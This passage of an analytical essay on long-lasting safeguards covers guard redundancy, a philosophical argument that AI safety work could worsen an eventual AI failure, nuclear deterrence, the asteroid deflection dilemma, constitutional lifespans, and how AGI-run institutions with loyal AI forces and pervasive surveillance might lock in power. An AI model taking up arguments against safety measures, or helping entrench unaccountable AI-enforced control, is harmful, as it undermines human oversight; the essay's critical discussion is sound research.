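Engineers can do better by using different technologies from different manufacturers and keeping them apart. But a backup can also break while it sits idle. Downer describes a reserve part in the Boeing 737's rudder control that was used so rarely that it could have failed without anyone noticing. A permanent safeguard's reserves might sit unused for centuries. And whatever defeats the main system after 300 years is likely to be something its designers never imagined, such as a new technology or a new kind of war, so they would have had no particular reason to protect the backup against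 it.

### How more guards can mean less security

Using people as backups creates further problems. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many experts wanted more guards at American nuclear sites. The political scientist Scott Sagan warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that this could backfire in three ways. Any new guard might be working for terrorists, and one such insider can be enough to defeat all the other guards. Guards may slacken if they expect their colleagues to do the work. Managers who feel well protected may take more risks, just as the townspeople did when they built houses behind the embankment.

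In *With safety and security, more can be less*, the designer Don Norman (2004) suspects that slackening helps explain the crash of NASA's Genesis spacecraft. Its designers had apparently put some switches in upside down, and more than 100 reviewers had missed the error. Norman adds that conscientious staff defeat safeguards that get in the way of their work, for example by propping open a locked door with a waste basket.

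Sagan illustrated his argument with invented numbers, and *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (Bunn, 2004) shows how much the results depend on them. In one of Sagan's models, a single guard is 75% effective and each extra guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Two guards together are then 84% effective, four are 76% effective and six are useless. If each extra guard instead reduces every guard's effectiveness to 85% of what it was, combined effectiveness peaks at about 92% with five guards and then declines slowly. If the loss is only 5% each time, adding guards raises combined effectiveness to nearly 100%.

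Bunn also lists reasons a larger force might work better. Some guards at American power plants said they would probably run away from a serious attack because they would be hopelessly outgunned, and they might stay if there were more of them. A larger force can also make sure nobody is ever alone with anything critical. Nobody had published data on how strong any of these effects were, so Bunn suggested measuring them in the mock attacks that nuclear sites already had to undergo.

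Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated a facility that hires more guards whenever security falls short. When the simulation included insiders, security improved for a while and then got worse, because the number of guards grew faster than the managers' ability to check on them. The managers responded by hiring still more guards. Risk-taking by overconfident managers didn't cause a decline by itself, but it left the facility more exposed to insiders. The simulation started from Sagan's hypotheses, so it shows that they are consistent with one another but provides little evidence of how common the problem is at real sites.

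Bunn's criticism seems fair, and Sagan didn't claim that extra guards always do harm. The lesson for a permanent safeguard is that somebody has to test the extra layers regularly, because people are poor at judging by intuition whether they help. Mock attacks can show how guards behave this year, but they are weaker evidence of how guards will behave after two centuries without an attack.

### Whether AI safety makes the eventual failure worse

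Philosophers have applied similar reasoning to AI. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety* (2024), start with a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk, which would help her climb higher but would not stop her falling. Giving it to her seems wrong, because a fall now would break a few bones and a fall later might kill her. They think that work to make AI safe might be like the chalk. Their argument has four premises:

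1. A safety failure is certain to happen at some point. They define a failure as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful AI can be expected to be when it first fails, the worse the world can be expected to be.
3. Safety measures raise the level of power that AI can be expected to have reached by its first failure.
4. People shouldn't do something if they expect it to make things worse.

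It follows that people shouldn't provide AI safety measures. Cappelen and colleagues call this a highly implausible conclusion from apparently sound reasoning, and they invite anyone who rejects it to say which premise is false. They don't extend the argument to ordinary precautions, since sterilising a scalpel doesn't help it become more dangerous. They consider three replies.

**Optimism** is the view that the first premise is false because safety might improve faster than the danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues reply that safety measures always depend on fallible people and devices, and that safety gets harder to improve as it approaches perfection, while doing damage takes no precision. They add that even if AI helped with safety, so that safety and danger grew at the same rate, chance fluctuations would eventually put danger ahead.

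Proponents of mitigation reject the second premise and try to make the failure less harmful, as a net would for a falling climber. According to the paper, mitigation runs into the same obstacles, can't bring back the dead, and may delay the failure until AI is more powerful. The paper concedes that some measures both prevent falls and soften them, such as handles on the rock that the climber can grab on the way down.

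**Holism** means considering what happens beyond the first failure. Preventing small failures could still be worthwhile because people might learn more from a big one, because the benefits of AI might outweigh even a final disaster, or because that disaster might be coming anyway. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that lessons would spread fast enough and that anyone can predict whether the benefits would outweigh the harm. They also point out that AI that looks safe attracts money, which could make the disaster happen sooner.

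The first premise is very strong, and the reply to optimism does not fully support it. Danger is certain to get ahead "sooner or later" only if the chance of it doing so doesn't shrink fast enough over time. If failure isn't certain, safety work can reduce the average harm even when it makes a failure worse. For example, if it cuts the chance of a failure from 100% to 60%, people are better off on average as long as the failure is less than two thirds worse.

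The second premise depends on what happens after an early failure. A climber who breaks her ankle goes home. But if AI kills 10,000 people and companies keep building more powerful systems, the early failure has only added 10,000 deaths to whatever comes later. Cappelen and colleagues reply that the same reasoning applies to each new climb, but this ignores that the climber falls more often without chalk. Their argument works best if a small disaster would persuade people to stop or slow down, which is hard to reconcile with their doubts about how quickly people learn.

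There is also a limit to how much worse a delayed failure can be. Cappelen and colleagues note that once the climber is high enough for a fall to be fatal, extra height makes no difference. If the first failure would be fatal even without safety measures, delaying it makes it no worse and gives people more time. The argument is most worrying when an early failure would be survivable and a later one would not.

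The third premise fits some permanent safeguards much better than others. A monitoring system that reassures companies enough to build stronger AI would act like the climber's chalk. A ban on building stronger AI would instead limit how much damage a failure could do, for as long as the ban held. Cappelen and colleagues suggest that their argument might lead to bans on some research or restrictions on hardware. So anyone who accepts the argument should still want safeguards that limit how powerful AI becomes.

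### Nuclear deterrence

Cappelen and colleagues leave open whether their argument applies to nuclear safety. The argument has an obvious parallel in nuclear deterrence. States try to prevent major wars by threatening nuclear retaliation, but if deterrence fails, the same weapons would make a major war far worse.

Its supporters think the trade is a good one. Knopf, reviewing the debate on the spread of nuclear weapons, explains that optimists believe deterrence greatly reduces the probability of major conventional war, and that many would welcome some new nuclear states if the spread were gradual. The classic statement of this view is Kenneth Waltz's 1981 paper, subtitled "More May Be Better".

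Suppose, with invented numbers, that without nuclear weapons the great powers would fight two wars a century, each killing 1% of humanity, and that a nuclear war would kill 25%. Deterrence then saves lives on average only if nuclear wars happen less often than once every 1,250 years. Nobody knows whether they do. There has been no nuclear war in the 81 years since 1945, but even if the risk were 1% a year, the chance of avoiding one for that long would be 44%. The record so far is compatible with a nuclear war every century or so or with one every 10,000 years.

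Downer reports Sagan's finding that false indications from safety devices and backup systems in the American missile-warning network nearly triggered nuclear wars. In *More Will Be Worse*, his contribution to the debate with Waltz, Sagan considers whether the United States should help new nuclear states make their weapons safer. He favours sharing technology that improves safety and security without making the weapons readier to use. But he warns that a broad policy of help could be highly counterproductive because of what it might lead those states to believe. This resembles the problem of managers who take more risks because they feel protected.

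Deterrence would also be hard to give up. A state that disarms alone loses its protection while its rivals keep theirs, much as a world that stops spraying particles loses the cooling but still has the greenhouse gases. In both cases, the safest way out is probably slow and needs most powerful countries to cooperate.

### Where people end up when a safeguard fails

Some failures only bring back the old danger, as when a ban on engineering deadly viruses lapses, but others leave people worse off than they were before the safeguard. A town with 2,000 houses on its flood plain cannot shrink back to 20 overnight, and a world that has masked two degrees of warming needs about a century to phase out the masking gently.

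The same safeguard can fail in either way, depending on what people did while it was working. A ban on dangerous viruses would be more like the embankment if, while it was in force, hospitals closed their isolation wards and nobody trained to make vaccines. Governments could prevent this by keeping the wards open and holding drills as if the ban had already failed. They could also limit the cooling from solar geoengineering to a few tenths of a degree, so that turning it off would never cause a shock. Such precautions cost money every year and look pointless while the safeguard holds, so over many centuries people will be tempted to drop them.

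The difference can be large even when the safeguard fails equally often. Suppose it has a 1% chance of failing in any century. If failure brings back a baseline risk of one in six, and people take a century to rebuild the safeguard, its failures add about 0.17 percentage points to the risk of extinction per century. If people have come to depend on it so heavily that half of all failures end in extinction, its failures add 0.5 percentage points, three times as much.

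## Asteroid deflection: a safeguard that can be used as a weapon

A system that can push an asteroid off a collision course with Earth can also push a harmless asteroid onto one. Scientists call this the deflection dilemma. Unlike an embankment, which does its damage when it fails, a deflection system could do the most damage while working as designed. The case is also unusual because astronomers have estimated how often asteroids strike Earth naturally and how many chances people would have to cause an impact.

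### How to move an asteroid

Earth travels its own diameter in about seven minutes, so an asteroid on a collision course will miss if it arrives several minutes early or late. Byers and Boley (2023), in *Planetary Defence*, explain that the most effective push is along the asteroid's path. This slightly changes how long the asteroid takes to orbit the Sun, and the difference adds up over the years. A change in speed of about a centimetre per second is enough with ten years' notice, but ten weeks' notice requires about a metre per second.

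A spacecraft could deflect an asteroid by crashing into it or by setting off nuclear explosions near it. An attacker could use the same methods to delay an asteroid that would otherwise have crossed Earth's path a few minutes ahead of the planet, so that it hits Earth.

### How many chances an attacker would have

The astronomers Carl Sagan and Steven Ostro set out the worry that asteroid deflection could be used as a weapon in *Long-Range Consequences Of Interplanetary Collisions* (1994). They estimated that an asteroid 1.5 kilometres across would strike with the energy of 100,000 megatons of TNT, end agriculture and probably kill more than a billion people. Impacts that large happen every few hundred thousand years on average, so the chance of such an impact in the next century was one in a few thousand.

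Sagan and Ostro thought that about 2,000 asteroids at least a kilometre across crossed Earth's orbit, though astronomers had found only about 100. Nuclear explosions totalling about 60 megatons could steer one of these, 1991 OA, into Earth in 2070. The largest bomb ever tested released about 50 megatons. Sagan and Ostro knew of no other way for a small number of nuclear weapons to destroy global civilisation.

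They did not trust deterrence to prevent this. They doubted that the threat of a nuclear counterstrike would have stopped Hitler, who in 1945 ordered the destruction of things that Germans would need to survive. They accepted that an attack would be hard to hide, because it would take several explosions and many countries would be watching an object like 1991 OA. But they wondered whether anyone would pay to monitor nuclear explosions 300 million kilometres away.

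They estimated the opportunities for misuse in *The Deflection Dilemma*, a book chapter from the same year written with Alan Harris and Gregory Canavan. A system able to change an asteroid's speed by about a metre per second would have about 100 such opportunities for every time Earth needed it.

Simple geometry gives a ratio of that size. A defender who finds an asteroid ten weeks before impact has to move it by about one Earth radius, which takes a push of about a metre per second. An attacker can choose the date, and the same push two years before impact moves an asteroid by about ten Earth radii. The defender needs the system only for asteroids heading for Earth, but the attacker can use nearly any asteroid heading for a disc ten times as wide as Earth. That disc has 100 times the area, so about 100 times as many asteroids pass through it. The real count is more complicated, because a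 push moves an asteroid much further along its path than sideways.

A weaker system would leave an attacker with fewer targets, but defenders would need more warning to use it. The chapter advised against building anything powerful enough to deflect an asteroid at a few days' notice.

Sagan and Ostro's article implies a much larger ratio. They expected about one of the 100 known asteroids to come within an attacker's reach each century, which would mean about 20 of the full 2,000. They put the odds against a natural impact in the century at 5,000 to 1, so there would be about 100,000 opportunities to attack for each real threat. They were probably assuming more explosives and longer preparation.

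Neither ratio measures the probability of an attack. With 100 opportunities for misuse for every real threat, misusing the system at one opportunity in 100 would cause as many impacts as it could prevent. If suitable asteroids pass Earth several times a century, an attacker never has to wait long, and the risk depends almost entirely on whether anyone with access to the system wants to use it as a weapon.

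### What the surveys have found since

Byers and Boley estimate that asteroids more than a kilometre across strike about once every 500,000 years, and that astronomers have probably found well over 90% of them. Jordan Stone, writing on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2025, puts the share found at 87%. Astronomers know of no large asteroid that will hit Earth in the next hundred years, so this century's risk comes from the ones they haven't found.

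| Share of large asteroids found and cleared | Average time between impacts by the rest | Chance per century |
|---|---|---|
| None | 500,000 years | 1 in 5,000 |
| 87% | 3.8 million years | 1 in 38,000 |
| 90% | 5 million years | 1 in 50,000 |
| 98% | 25 million years | 1 in 250,000 |

In 1994, a deflection system would have done more harm than good if its chance of misuse had been above one in a few thousand per century. With 90% of the large asteroids found, that threshold is at most one in 50,000. It would be that high only if the system could stop every natural impact, and the system could not deflect an asteroid that nobody had seen.

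Astronomers have been slower to find smaller asteroids. *NASA's Flimsy Argument for Nuclear Weapons*, in Scientific American, forecast that if NASA found 98% of objects at least 400 metres across by 2020, one of the remaining 80 would hit Earth only once in five million years. But Byers and Boley reported in 2023 that astronomers had found only about 30% of objects between 140 metres and a kilometre across, which could devastate a region, though probably not end civilisation.

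The surveys are limited as a lasting safeguard because the large asteroids they have not yet found may be the hardest to see. Chapman, Durda and Gold (2001), in *The Comet/Asteroid Impact Hazard*, mention very dark ones and those that stay mostly inside Earth's orbit, where the Sun's glare hides them. There might also be less warning of an impact by such an asteroid than by most others.

The other weakness is that astronomers usually predict impacts only about 100 years ahead, because small forces, including the push from heat an asteroid gives off after the Sun has warmed it, gradually shift its orbit. Later generations will have to keep checking the known asteroids as well as looking for new ones. If they stop, the risk returns to about one in 5,000 per century.

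Surveying for asteroids lowers the risk from natural impacts, but a complete catalogue would also help attackers. Sagan and Ostro thought that once astronomers had found nearly all the large asteroids, someone might need only a few years to pick a suitable one, alter its orbit and crash it into Earth.

### Whether anyone would use an asteroid as a weapon

Founders Pledge's *Why we don't worry about asteroid weapons*, written to advise donors, argues that Sagan and his colleagues overstated the danger. An asteroid is a poor weapon for a state with military aims. It can be used only once, everyone can see it coming, and a large one would harm the attacker's own country. A RAND study quoted in the piece found that even in the best case, months would pass between the decision to attack and the impact. By then the dispute might be over, or the victim might have pushed the asteroid away.

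Founders Pledge also argues that deflecting an asteroid is easier than aiming one. A defender only has to make the asteroid miss Earth, whereas an attacker has to hit it, and hitting a particular country takes even more accuracy. For cults or terrorists who want to kill nearly everyone, an engineered disease would be far cheaper. These arguments had some influence on 80,000 Hours, which in late 2024 revised a profile that had called deliberate deflection possibly the greatest threat to Earth from space this century.

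The first argument is convincing for most governments, though Founders Pledge admits that military bureaucracies sometimes pursue weapons with little military use, as the Soviet Union did with some of its biological weapons. The argument about targeting is weaker. Sagan and Ostro had already accepted that hitting Earth is harder than missing it, but not by orders of magnitude. Defence also needs accuracy. Sagan and Ostro wanted to "herd" an asteroid with a series of small explosions and measure its path after each one, because a single big explosion might break it up. *Scientific American* adds that a careless push could put the asteroid into an orbit that brings it back a few years later. A defence precise enough to avoid these mistakes would be much closer to being able to aim an asteroid.

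The argument that attackers would choose cheaper weapons is strongest if they would otherwise have to build their own deflection system. If a government already has one ready, attackers only need to take control of it. Founders Pledge considers a cyber-attack on a deflection test and replies that a system designed only to push asteroids away might not be able to push one into Earth. It also points out that hijackers could switch off a real deflection mission while an asteroid was on its way.

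Vision of Earth's *Asteroid Manipulation Poster* (2019) predicts, by contrast, that better ways of moving asteroids will favour attack over defence. It proposes international rules to keep any object more than 20 metres across from coming closer than high lunar orbit, an inspection agency and, at the strictest level, enforcement that no country can veto. An agency with that much power would be worth capturing. Most of the poster's estimates are its authors' own.

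Founders Pledge thinks asteroid weapons are unlikely but gives no probability. Anyone who thinks misuse is less likely than an impact by an undiscovered asteroid must be more than 99.998% sure that nobody will misuse the system in a given century, which is a lot of confidence to have in politics. Sagan and Ostro could therefore be right that the defence is more dangerous than the asteroids, even if Founders Pledge is right that donors should spend their money elsewhere.

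Ord takes a similar view in *The Precipice*. He calls a self-inflicted impact "extremely unlikely" but thinks it may still be a bigger risk than a natural one. He thinks it unlikely partly because some methods, such as nuclear explosions, could knock an asteroid off course but not aim it at a particular country, and he suggests that these might be the best ones to develop. This would make an asteroid less useful in a war, but it would do less to stop somebody who wanted to end civilisation and did not care where the asteroid landed. *Scientific American* objects to nuclear deflection because of the same lack of control, so a method that is harder to misuse may also be a worse defence.

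### Accidents and half-successes

People could also move an asteroid towards Earth by mistake. Stone worries mainly about mining companies, which will probably choose asteroids that pass close to Earth because they are cheaper to reach. A spacecraft might crash into one, or the material that miners throw off might push it like a weak rocket. Stone thinks any single change would probably be tiny, but that many could add up over decades, and that companies might not report them because their plans are commercial secrets. Astronomers would then predict impacts from out-of-date orbits. Nobody has measured how large this effect would be, and a duty to report changes would remove much of the danger.

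Even a deflection attempted in good faith can harm people who were never in danger. If the push is only partly successful, the asteroid still hits Earth, but in a different place. *From impact refugees to deterritorialized states* (2021) calls this the "Real Deflection Dilemma" and notes that a state able to divert an asteroid only partially could choose which region to protect. Graham and Wiener would call this shift of danger a risk transfer.

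### Building a defence only when somebody needs it

Sagan and Ostro proposed looking for asteroids immediately but waiting to build a deflection system until somebody found one on course to hit Earth. They supported a proposed survey called Spaceguard, which would use six telescopes to find more than 95% of asteroids at least a kilometre across within 30 years, for $300 million. The survey would probably give decades of warning, so waiting would sacrifice almost nothing, and the technology eventually used would probably be cheaper and safer.

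A deflection system kept ready is better than one built on demand only when astronomers find an asteroid too late to build a system but early enough for an existing one to reach it. Suppose, as a guess, that a tenth of the impacts by undiscovered large asteroids fall in that interval. If undiscovered large asteroids hit Earth once in five million years, a standing system would prevent one impact every 50 million years. It would be worth having only if its chance of misuse were below one in 500,000 per century.

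The main objection to waiting is that spacecraft take a long time to develop. *Threats from space* (2014) therefore argues for discussing methods early. Canavan, in *What Can We Do About It?*, wanted experiments on deflection as well as detection and thought the danger justified spending $50 million to $100 million a year. He had helped write *The Deflection Dilemma*, so he supported these experiments even though he recognised the dilemma.

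Testing parts of a deflection system is a compromise between waiting to build one and keeping one ready. In 2022 NASA's DART mission changed the orbit of an asteroid 160 metres across by crashing a spacecraft into it. But according to Stone, nobody has a proven way to deflect anything more than a kilometre across, and no mission of any kind is ready to launch at short notice. So the world is roughly following Sagan and Ostro's advice to wait, though mostly because governments have given deflection little priority.

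DART was small and its target was no threat to Earth, but Open Forum's *Planet wars* criticises the mission for being run only by American organisations, and proposes a ban on any single government or company changing an asteroid's orbit. In 1994, Sagan and Ostro thought it "wildly unrealistic" to control the technology internationally, either by spreading it among many countries that could check one another or by restricting it to the United Nations.

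Governments can still settle who would decide on a deflection before they build anything. Byers and Boley point out that nobody has agreed who would judge the evidence and order a deflection, or what would happen if a permanent member of the Security Council vetoed it. The Outer Space Institute (2023) wants such decisions made before anyone discovers a threat, and prefers non-nuclear deflection. Such an agreement would save time in an emergency without giving anyone the means to move an asteroid.

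Waiting to build a defence also depends on the public staying calm. Sagan and Ostro expected a thorough survey to reveal thousands of near misses before it found one real threat. They feared that a frightened public would then demand a defence against asteroids that were not going to hit, creating the danger they wanted to avoid. They recommended calculating orbits accurately and educating the public honestly.

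### Which objects would give enough warning

The case for waiting to build a deflection system is strongest for large asteroids. Morrison (2005), in *Defending the Earth Against Asteroids*, explains that an asteroid usually flies past Earth many times before it hits, so a survey should spot it at least several decades before impact. He thought an asteroid about five kilometres across might be enough to cause human extinction, and that astronomers had already found all the asteroids of that size. The survey therefore removed most of the extinction risk from asteroids for the next century without a deflection system.

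Small asteroids can arrive with almost no warning. On 24 July 2019 astronomers discovered one between 57 and 130 metres across, and a day later it passed within 65,000 kilometres of Earth, about a sixth of the distance to the Moon. A direct hit on a large city could have killed millions of people, though it would not have threatened civilisation. No deflection system likely to exist soon could have moved the asteroid far enough in a day, and for the smallest dangerous asteroids evacuation may be a better response than deflection.

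Long-period comets are hard to defend against because they come from far beyond the planets, move faster than asteroids and give only a few months' warning. In 2020 a space telescope found the comet NEOWISE only about four months before people could see it with the naked eye. Sagan and Ostro thought comets might make up as much as a quarter of the serious danger. Chapman and colleagues put the share between a few percent and nearly half, while Harris, Boslough and colleagues called comets a minor fraction of potential impactors in a later review, *Asteroid impacts and modern civilization* (2015). Comets matter more at the largest sizes, and because astronomers have found the biggest asteroids, comets probably account for most of the remaining extinction risk from impacts.

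A standing defence would be most useful against comets, but it would need unusual power to deflect a large, fast object within months. The same power would give an attacker many more asteroids to choose from when steering one towards Earth. Sagan and Ostro judged such a defence probably unaffordable and its risks even less acceptable than those of a defence against asteroids. They hoped that people would one day place detectors far from the Sun to give earlier warning. Chapman and colleagues estimated that finding kilometre-sized comets before they came as close as Jupiter would take about thirty ground-based telescopes with 10-metre mirrors. They considered that impractical and weren't sure it would give enough warning.

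## How long institutions built to last have survived

Most of the failure rates used so far for permanent safeguards were invented, because no such safeguard has existed long enough to have a record. The record of national constitutions is probably the best substitute. Their drafters usually want them to last, and they restrain powerful people who would often like to be rid of them.

### The record since 1789

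Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton (2007), in *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions*, tried to list every constitution adopted by independent states since 1789, except the United Kingdom. They counted a document if its text called it a constitution or basic law, made it the country's highest law, or set up or suspended a branch of government. By 2006 there had been 792. Governments had replaced 518 and formally suspended another 82, leaving 192 in force.

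On their definition, a constitution ends when a government suspends it or replaces it without following its rules for amendment. A change made under those rules is only an amendment, however large. The United States Constitution counts as a replacement for the Articles of Confederation because its writers ignored the procedure for amending the Articles.

Half of all constitutions end within 18 years, and only 19% last 50 years. About 7% last less than two years. The average lifespan is 32 years in Western Europe, 12.4 in Latin America and 10.2 in Africa. Governments don't seem to have got better at making constitutions last, since the average lifespan was 21 years up to the First World War and has been 12 since. The decline remains after allowing for wars, coups and the other causes in the study.

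*The Endurance of National Constitutions* (Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, 2009) puts the median lifespan of national constitutions at 19 years. The publisher's description gives the median as nine years in one place, but this is evidently a misprint, since it gives nineteen elsewhere.

The evidence is less consistent on whether the risk falls with age, which matters a great deal for a permanent safeguard. The 2007 paper found that constitutions were most likely to end at around ten and again at around thirty-five, and that they did not become secure until almost fifty. The book shows a single peak, according to an extract in I-CONnect's *Are Constitutions like Marriage?* (2009). At age 15, about 27 constitutions in every thousand end each year, and by age 50 the rate has fallen to about 20 in a thousand. Both figures look too low, because the yearly rate would have to average about 36 in a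 thousand for half of all constitutions to end within 19 years. But in both the paper and the book, old constitutions are safer than young ones.

### The chance of lasting a century

If half of all constitutions end within 19 years, at a constant rate, a constitution's chance of lasting a century is (1/2)^(100/19), or about 2.6%. *Democratization and Countermajoritarian Institutions* (Alberts, Warshaw and Weingast, 2012) estimates a half-life of 16 years for democratic constitutions, which would give a 1.3% chance.

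Ginsburg and Melton (2014) found in *Norway's Enduring Constitution* that 14 of more than 900 constitutions, or about 1.5%, had reached the age of 100. This percentage understates a constitution's chance of lasting a century, because most of the 900 were adopted too recently to have reached that age by 2014.

A fairer test uses only constitutions written long enough ago to have reached 100 years. Ginsburg and Melton report that independent states wrote 37 constitutions between 1789 and 1814. Three of them (8%), those of the United States, Sweden and Norway, lasted at least 100 years.

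| Evidence | Chance of lasting 100 years |
|---|---|
| Half-life of 16 years for democratic constitutions, at a constant rate | 1.3% |
| All constitutions up to 2014, including young ones | 1.5% |
| Median of 19 years, at a constant rate | 2.6% |
| 19% in force at age 50, with 2% of the rest ending each year after that | 7% |
| Constitutions written from 1789 to 1814 | 8% |

Constitutions that survive their first century are less likely to end in their second. By 2014, the 14 oldest had lasted a combined 790 years or so beyond their first centuries, and four of them had ended. That is about one ending per 200 years of combined survival, or a risk of about 40% per century. Because this estimate rests on only four endings, the true risk could be as low as 13% or as high as 73%.

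Even 40% is 25 times the total risk of 1.6% in the earlier invented example, and more than twice Ord's one in six. But constitutions often end without anything like a brittle failure. Sweden and Switzerland replaced theirs peacefully in 1974 and 2000, while Liberia's ended with a coup in 1980. The record shows how often people stop using institutions their founders meant to last, and only some of those endings do harm.

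### What counts as surviving

A new constitution may keep many of the old rules. Elkins and colleagues compared constitutions on 92 features, such as the bodies they set up and the powers of those bodies. The correlation between a constitution and its replacement was 0.53, compared with 0.98 for a constitution before and after a year of amendments. In 1990 Afghanistan made minor changes to its constitution and called the result a new one. If a safeguard carried over, the 97% risk per century overstates its chance of failing.

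The dataset can also overstate how long a constitution has survived. South Korea has completely rewritten its constitution several times, but the dataset does not count these changes as endings because they were made by amendment. Norway has amended its constitution 316 times since November 1814. The original text restricted the vote to property holders and civil servants, and it barred Jews from the country until 1851 and Jesuits until 1956.

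Norway's constitution says that amendments must never contradict its principles or alter its "spirit". This resembles a rule that lets an institution revise its methods but not its purpose. While that clause was in force, Norwegians gradually turned a constitutional monarchy into a parliamentary system. They may well have been right to do so, but the drafters of 1814 might not have seen the result as true to the constitution's spirit.

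A text can also stay in force while the people in power ignore it. Elkins and colleagues say that Mexico's 1917 constitution didn't match the country's politics until the 1940s, and that real political competition came only after amendments in the 1990s. A safeguard that was in force but ignored would still count as working in the dataset.

### Why constitutions end

Elkins and colleagues trace most endings of constitutions to a president or other leader who wants more power than the constitution allows. The leader can accept the limits, change them by amendment or a friendly court ruling, or throw the constitution out. The choice depends partly on whether others would resist. No outside authority enforces a constitution, so citizens and officials have to do it together, and each is safer staying quiet unless the others act too. A written rule helps because everyone can see the same violation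 at the same time.

The study then tested which circumstances went with a higher or lower risk in a given year, holding the others constant.

| Circumstance | Change in the yearly risk that a constitution ends |
|---|---|
| A coup that year or in the previous two | 2.2 times as high |
| Defeat in war | 1.5 times as high |
| Each new constitution in a neighbouring country in the past five years | 12% higher |
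| A court with the power to review laws | 43% lower |
| The easiest amendment rules, compared with the hardest | 95% lower |

More than half of constitutions survive wars and coups. Constitutions approved by a referendum or an elected convention tend to last longer in democracies but not in dictatorships, where a referendum shows little about what people want.

### Whether flexible rules last longer

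Constitutions that are easier to amend tend to last much longer. A constitution one standard deviation easier to amend than average has a 70% chance of lasting 50 years, while one that is one standard deviation harder to amend has a 13% chance. If these survival rates held for the next 50 years, 49% of the first kind and under 2% of the second would last a century. The proposed explanation is that leaders who can amend a constitution have less reason to discard it.

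Some of this gap comes from how an ending is defined, because a flexible constitution can be amended to make changes that would require replacing a rigid one. In the 1990s and 2000s, presidents in Brazil, Argentina and Colombia amended their constitutions so that they could run again. Alberto Fujimori in Peru and Hugo Chávez in Venezuela could not get amendments through, so they brought in new constitutions that extended the presidential term. The three amended constitutions count as survivors and the two that were replaced do not, but a safeguard meant to limit a president's time in office would have failed in all five countries.

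In Mexico, by contrast, no president has broken the one-term limit in the 1917 constitution, mainly because Mexicans respect the document, according to the same account. The Honduran limit, which nobody could lawfully amend, lasted 33 years.

The study's measure of flexibility is also open to doubt. It estimated how easy a constitution was to amend from the written procedures, such as the majority needed and the number of bodies that had to agree. Ginsburg and Melton, two of the study's three authors, later questioned how much those procedures matter in *Does the Constitutional Amendment Rule Matter at All?* (2014). They found that the amendment rule predicts constitutional change less well than a country's "amendment culture", measured by how often the country had amended its previous constitution. Tarabar and Young (2019), in *What Constitutes a Constitutional Amendment Culture?*, agree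 that measures of rigidity often fail to predict how many amendments a country makes. Their study covers up to 128 periods of constitutional history in 54 countries and links frequent amendment to individualistic societies that plan for the long term.

In *Constitutional Rigidity and Amendment Rate*, a chapter of a 2025 book on the constitutions of all democratic countries, the political scientist George Tsebelis argues that rigid rules do make amendments rarer. Flexible rules allow frequent amendment but don't guarantee it, so a simple correlation can miss the effect. Tsebelis also argues that constitutional courts become more independent where the constitution is harder to amend, because politicians find it harder to overrule them. If so, a heavily entrenched safeguard would depend even more on whoever interprets it.

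Tsebelis and his opponents disagree about how often people amend constitutions, not how long constitutions last, so their dispute does not refute the finding on flexibility. Ginsburg and Melton still recommended flexible rules in their paper on Norway. But if written procedures are a poor guide to how hard amendment really is, some of the gap between 70% and 13% probably reflects other differences between the countries. The United States constitution is the oldest still in force and is often called the hardest in the world to amend. Overall, the evidence leans weakly against heavy entrenchment as a way to make a rule last.

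### Why AGI could make the record misleading

All these constitutions depended on people. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue in their Forethought paper that past instability is therefore weak evidence about institutions run by AGI. They explain how a dominant institution, one with unchallenged military and economic power, could avoid four things that have brought governments down.

Foreign intervention is the most obvious threat to an institution built to last. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" fell after 12 years, when it lost the Second World War. Outsiders can also change a country without conquering it. Japan's government had almost eliminated guns, but it rearmed after an American fleet arrived in 1853. A world government would have no outsiders to fear on Earth.

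Leaders also grow old and die, and their successors may want something different. Ageless AI officials would avoid this problem, but ageing may matter less than it seems. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman mention an analysis by Anders Sandberg in which the average dictator would have stayed in power only four years longer without ageing. In the constitutional data, an ordinary change of leader is associated with a slightly lower risk that the constitution ends.

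New technology can change what people value or which groups become powerful. Farming brought people together in larger groups and favoured hierarchy, and the printing press helped Protestantism spread. Such changes would stop if there were no major technologies left to invent. Even before then, a new invention would be unlikely to let a weak group overtake an institution that already controlled nearly everything.

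That leaves rebellion. Some rebellions succeed because soldiers and officials join them or stand aside, which a loyal AI force would not do. Others succeed even though the army resists, but this would be close to impossible against a strong enough institution, which could watch everyone closely enough to stop them from building dangerous weapons or a rival power.

Only a global natural disaster could destroy an institution that kept copies of everything it needed in many places. Such a disaster could threaten civilisation mainly by filling the air with enough dust to block the Sun for a few years, and a well-prepared AI civilisation could survive that by using other sources of energy.

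Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman are less sure that a society could stay stable for trillions of years than for millions, but they still consider a probability of at least 20% fairly robust for trillions. These are estimates of what people could build, and are much weaker evidence about whether anyone will build it.

Their argument does weaken the comparison with constitutions, because war and coups are among the clearest dangers in the historical data and a world government with a loyal AI army would face far less of either. It is less clear that AGI would protect a rule from the ambitious leader at the centre of Elkins and colleagues' theory. AI officials loyal to that leader would not put up the resistance that used to protect the rule.

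Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman also say that their list of four causes is incomplete, and a safeguard would have to avoid nearly every cause. A median lifespan of 19 years corresponds to a total hazard of about 3.65 per century. If AGI removed 99% of that hazard, the risk would still be 3.6% per century, more than the total in the earlier invented example. Getting the risk below 1% per century would mean removing about 99.7% of the hazard, and an even chance of lasting a million years would require removing about 99.998%.

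### How much evidence a very low failure rate needs

Suppose someone claims that a safeguard has less than a 1% chance of failing per century. A record of 100 centuries without failure would be weak support for the claim, because a safeguard with exactly a 1% chance would last that long about 37% of the time. Supporting the claim with 95% confidence requires a record that such a safeguard would achieve only 5% of the time. Since 0.99^298 is about 0.05, the safeguard would have to run for about 298 centuries without failing. That is roughly 30,000 years, nearly six times as long as people have had writing.

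Real institutions have short records by this standard. The United States Constitution has been in force for 237 years, which rules out, at 95% confidence, only failure rates above about 72% per century. Even this is generous, since people notice the Constitution because it has outlasted the others. A thousand years without failure would rule out only rates above 26% per century.

Researchers could combine the records of many similar institutions. A hundred lasting three centuries each would supply the same 300 centuries, provided that none failed and their risks of failure were independent. One failure would raise the requirement to about 470 centuries. But only one world government can exist at a time, so nobody could collect a sample of them.

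Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest testing AI systems in large numbers of simulated situations. A computer might run through 300 centuries of invented history in a week. This could reveal many faults, but the simulations would contain only the dangers somebody had thought to include.

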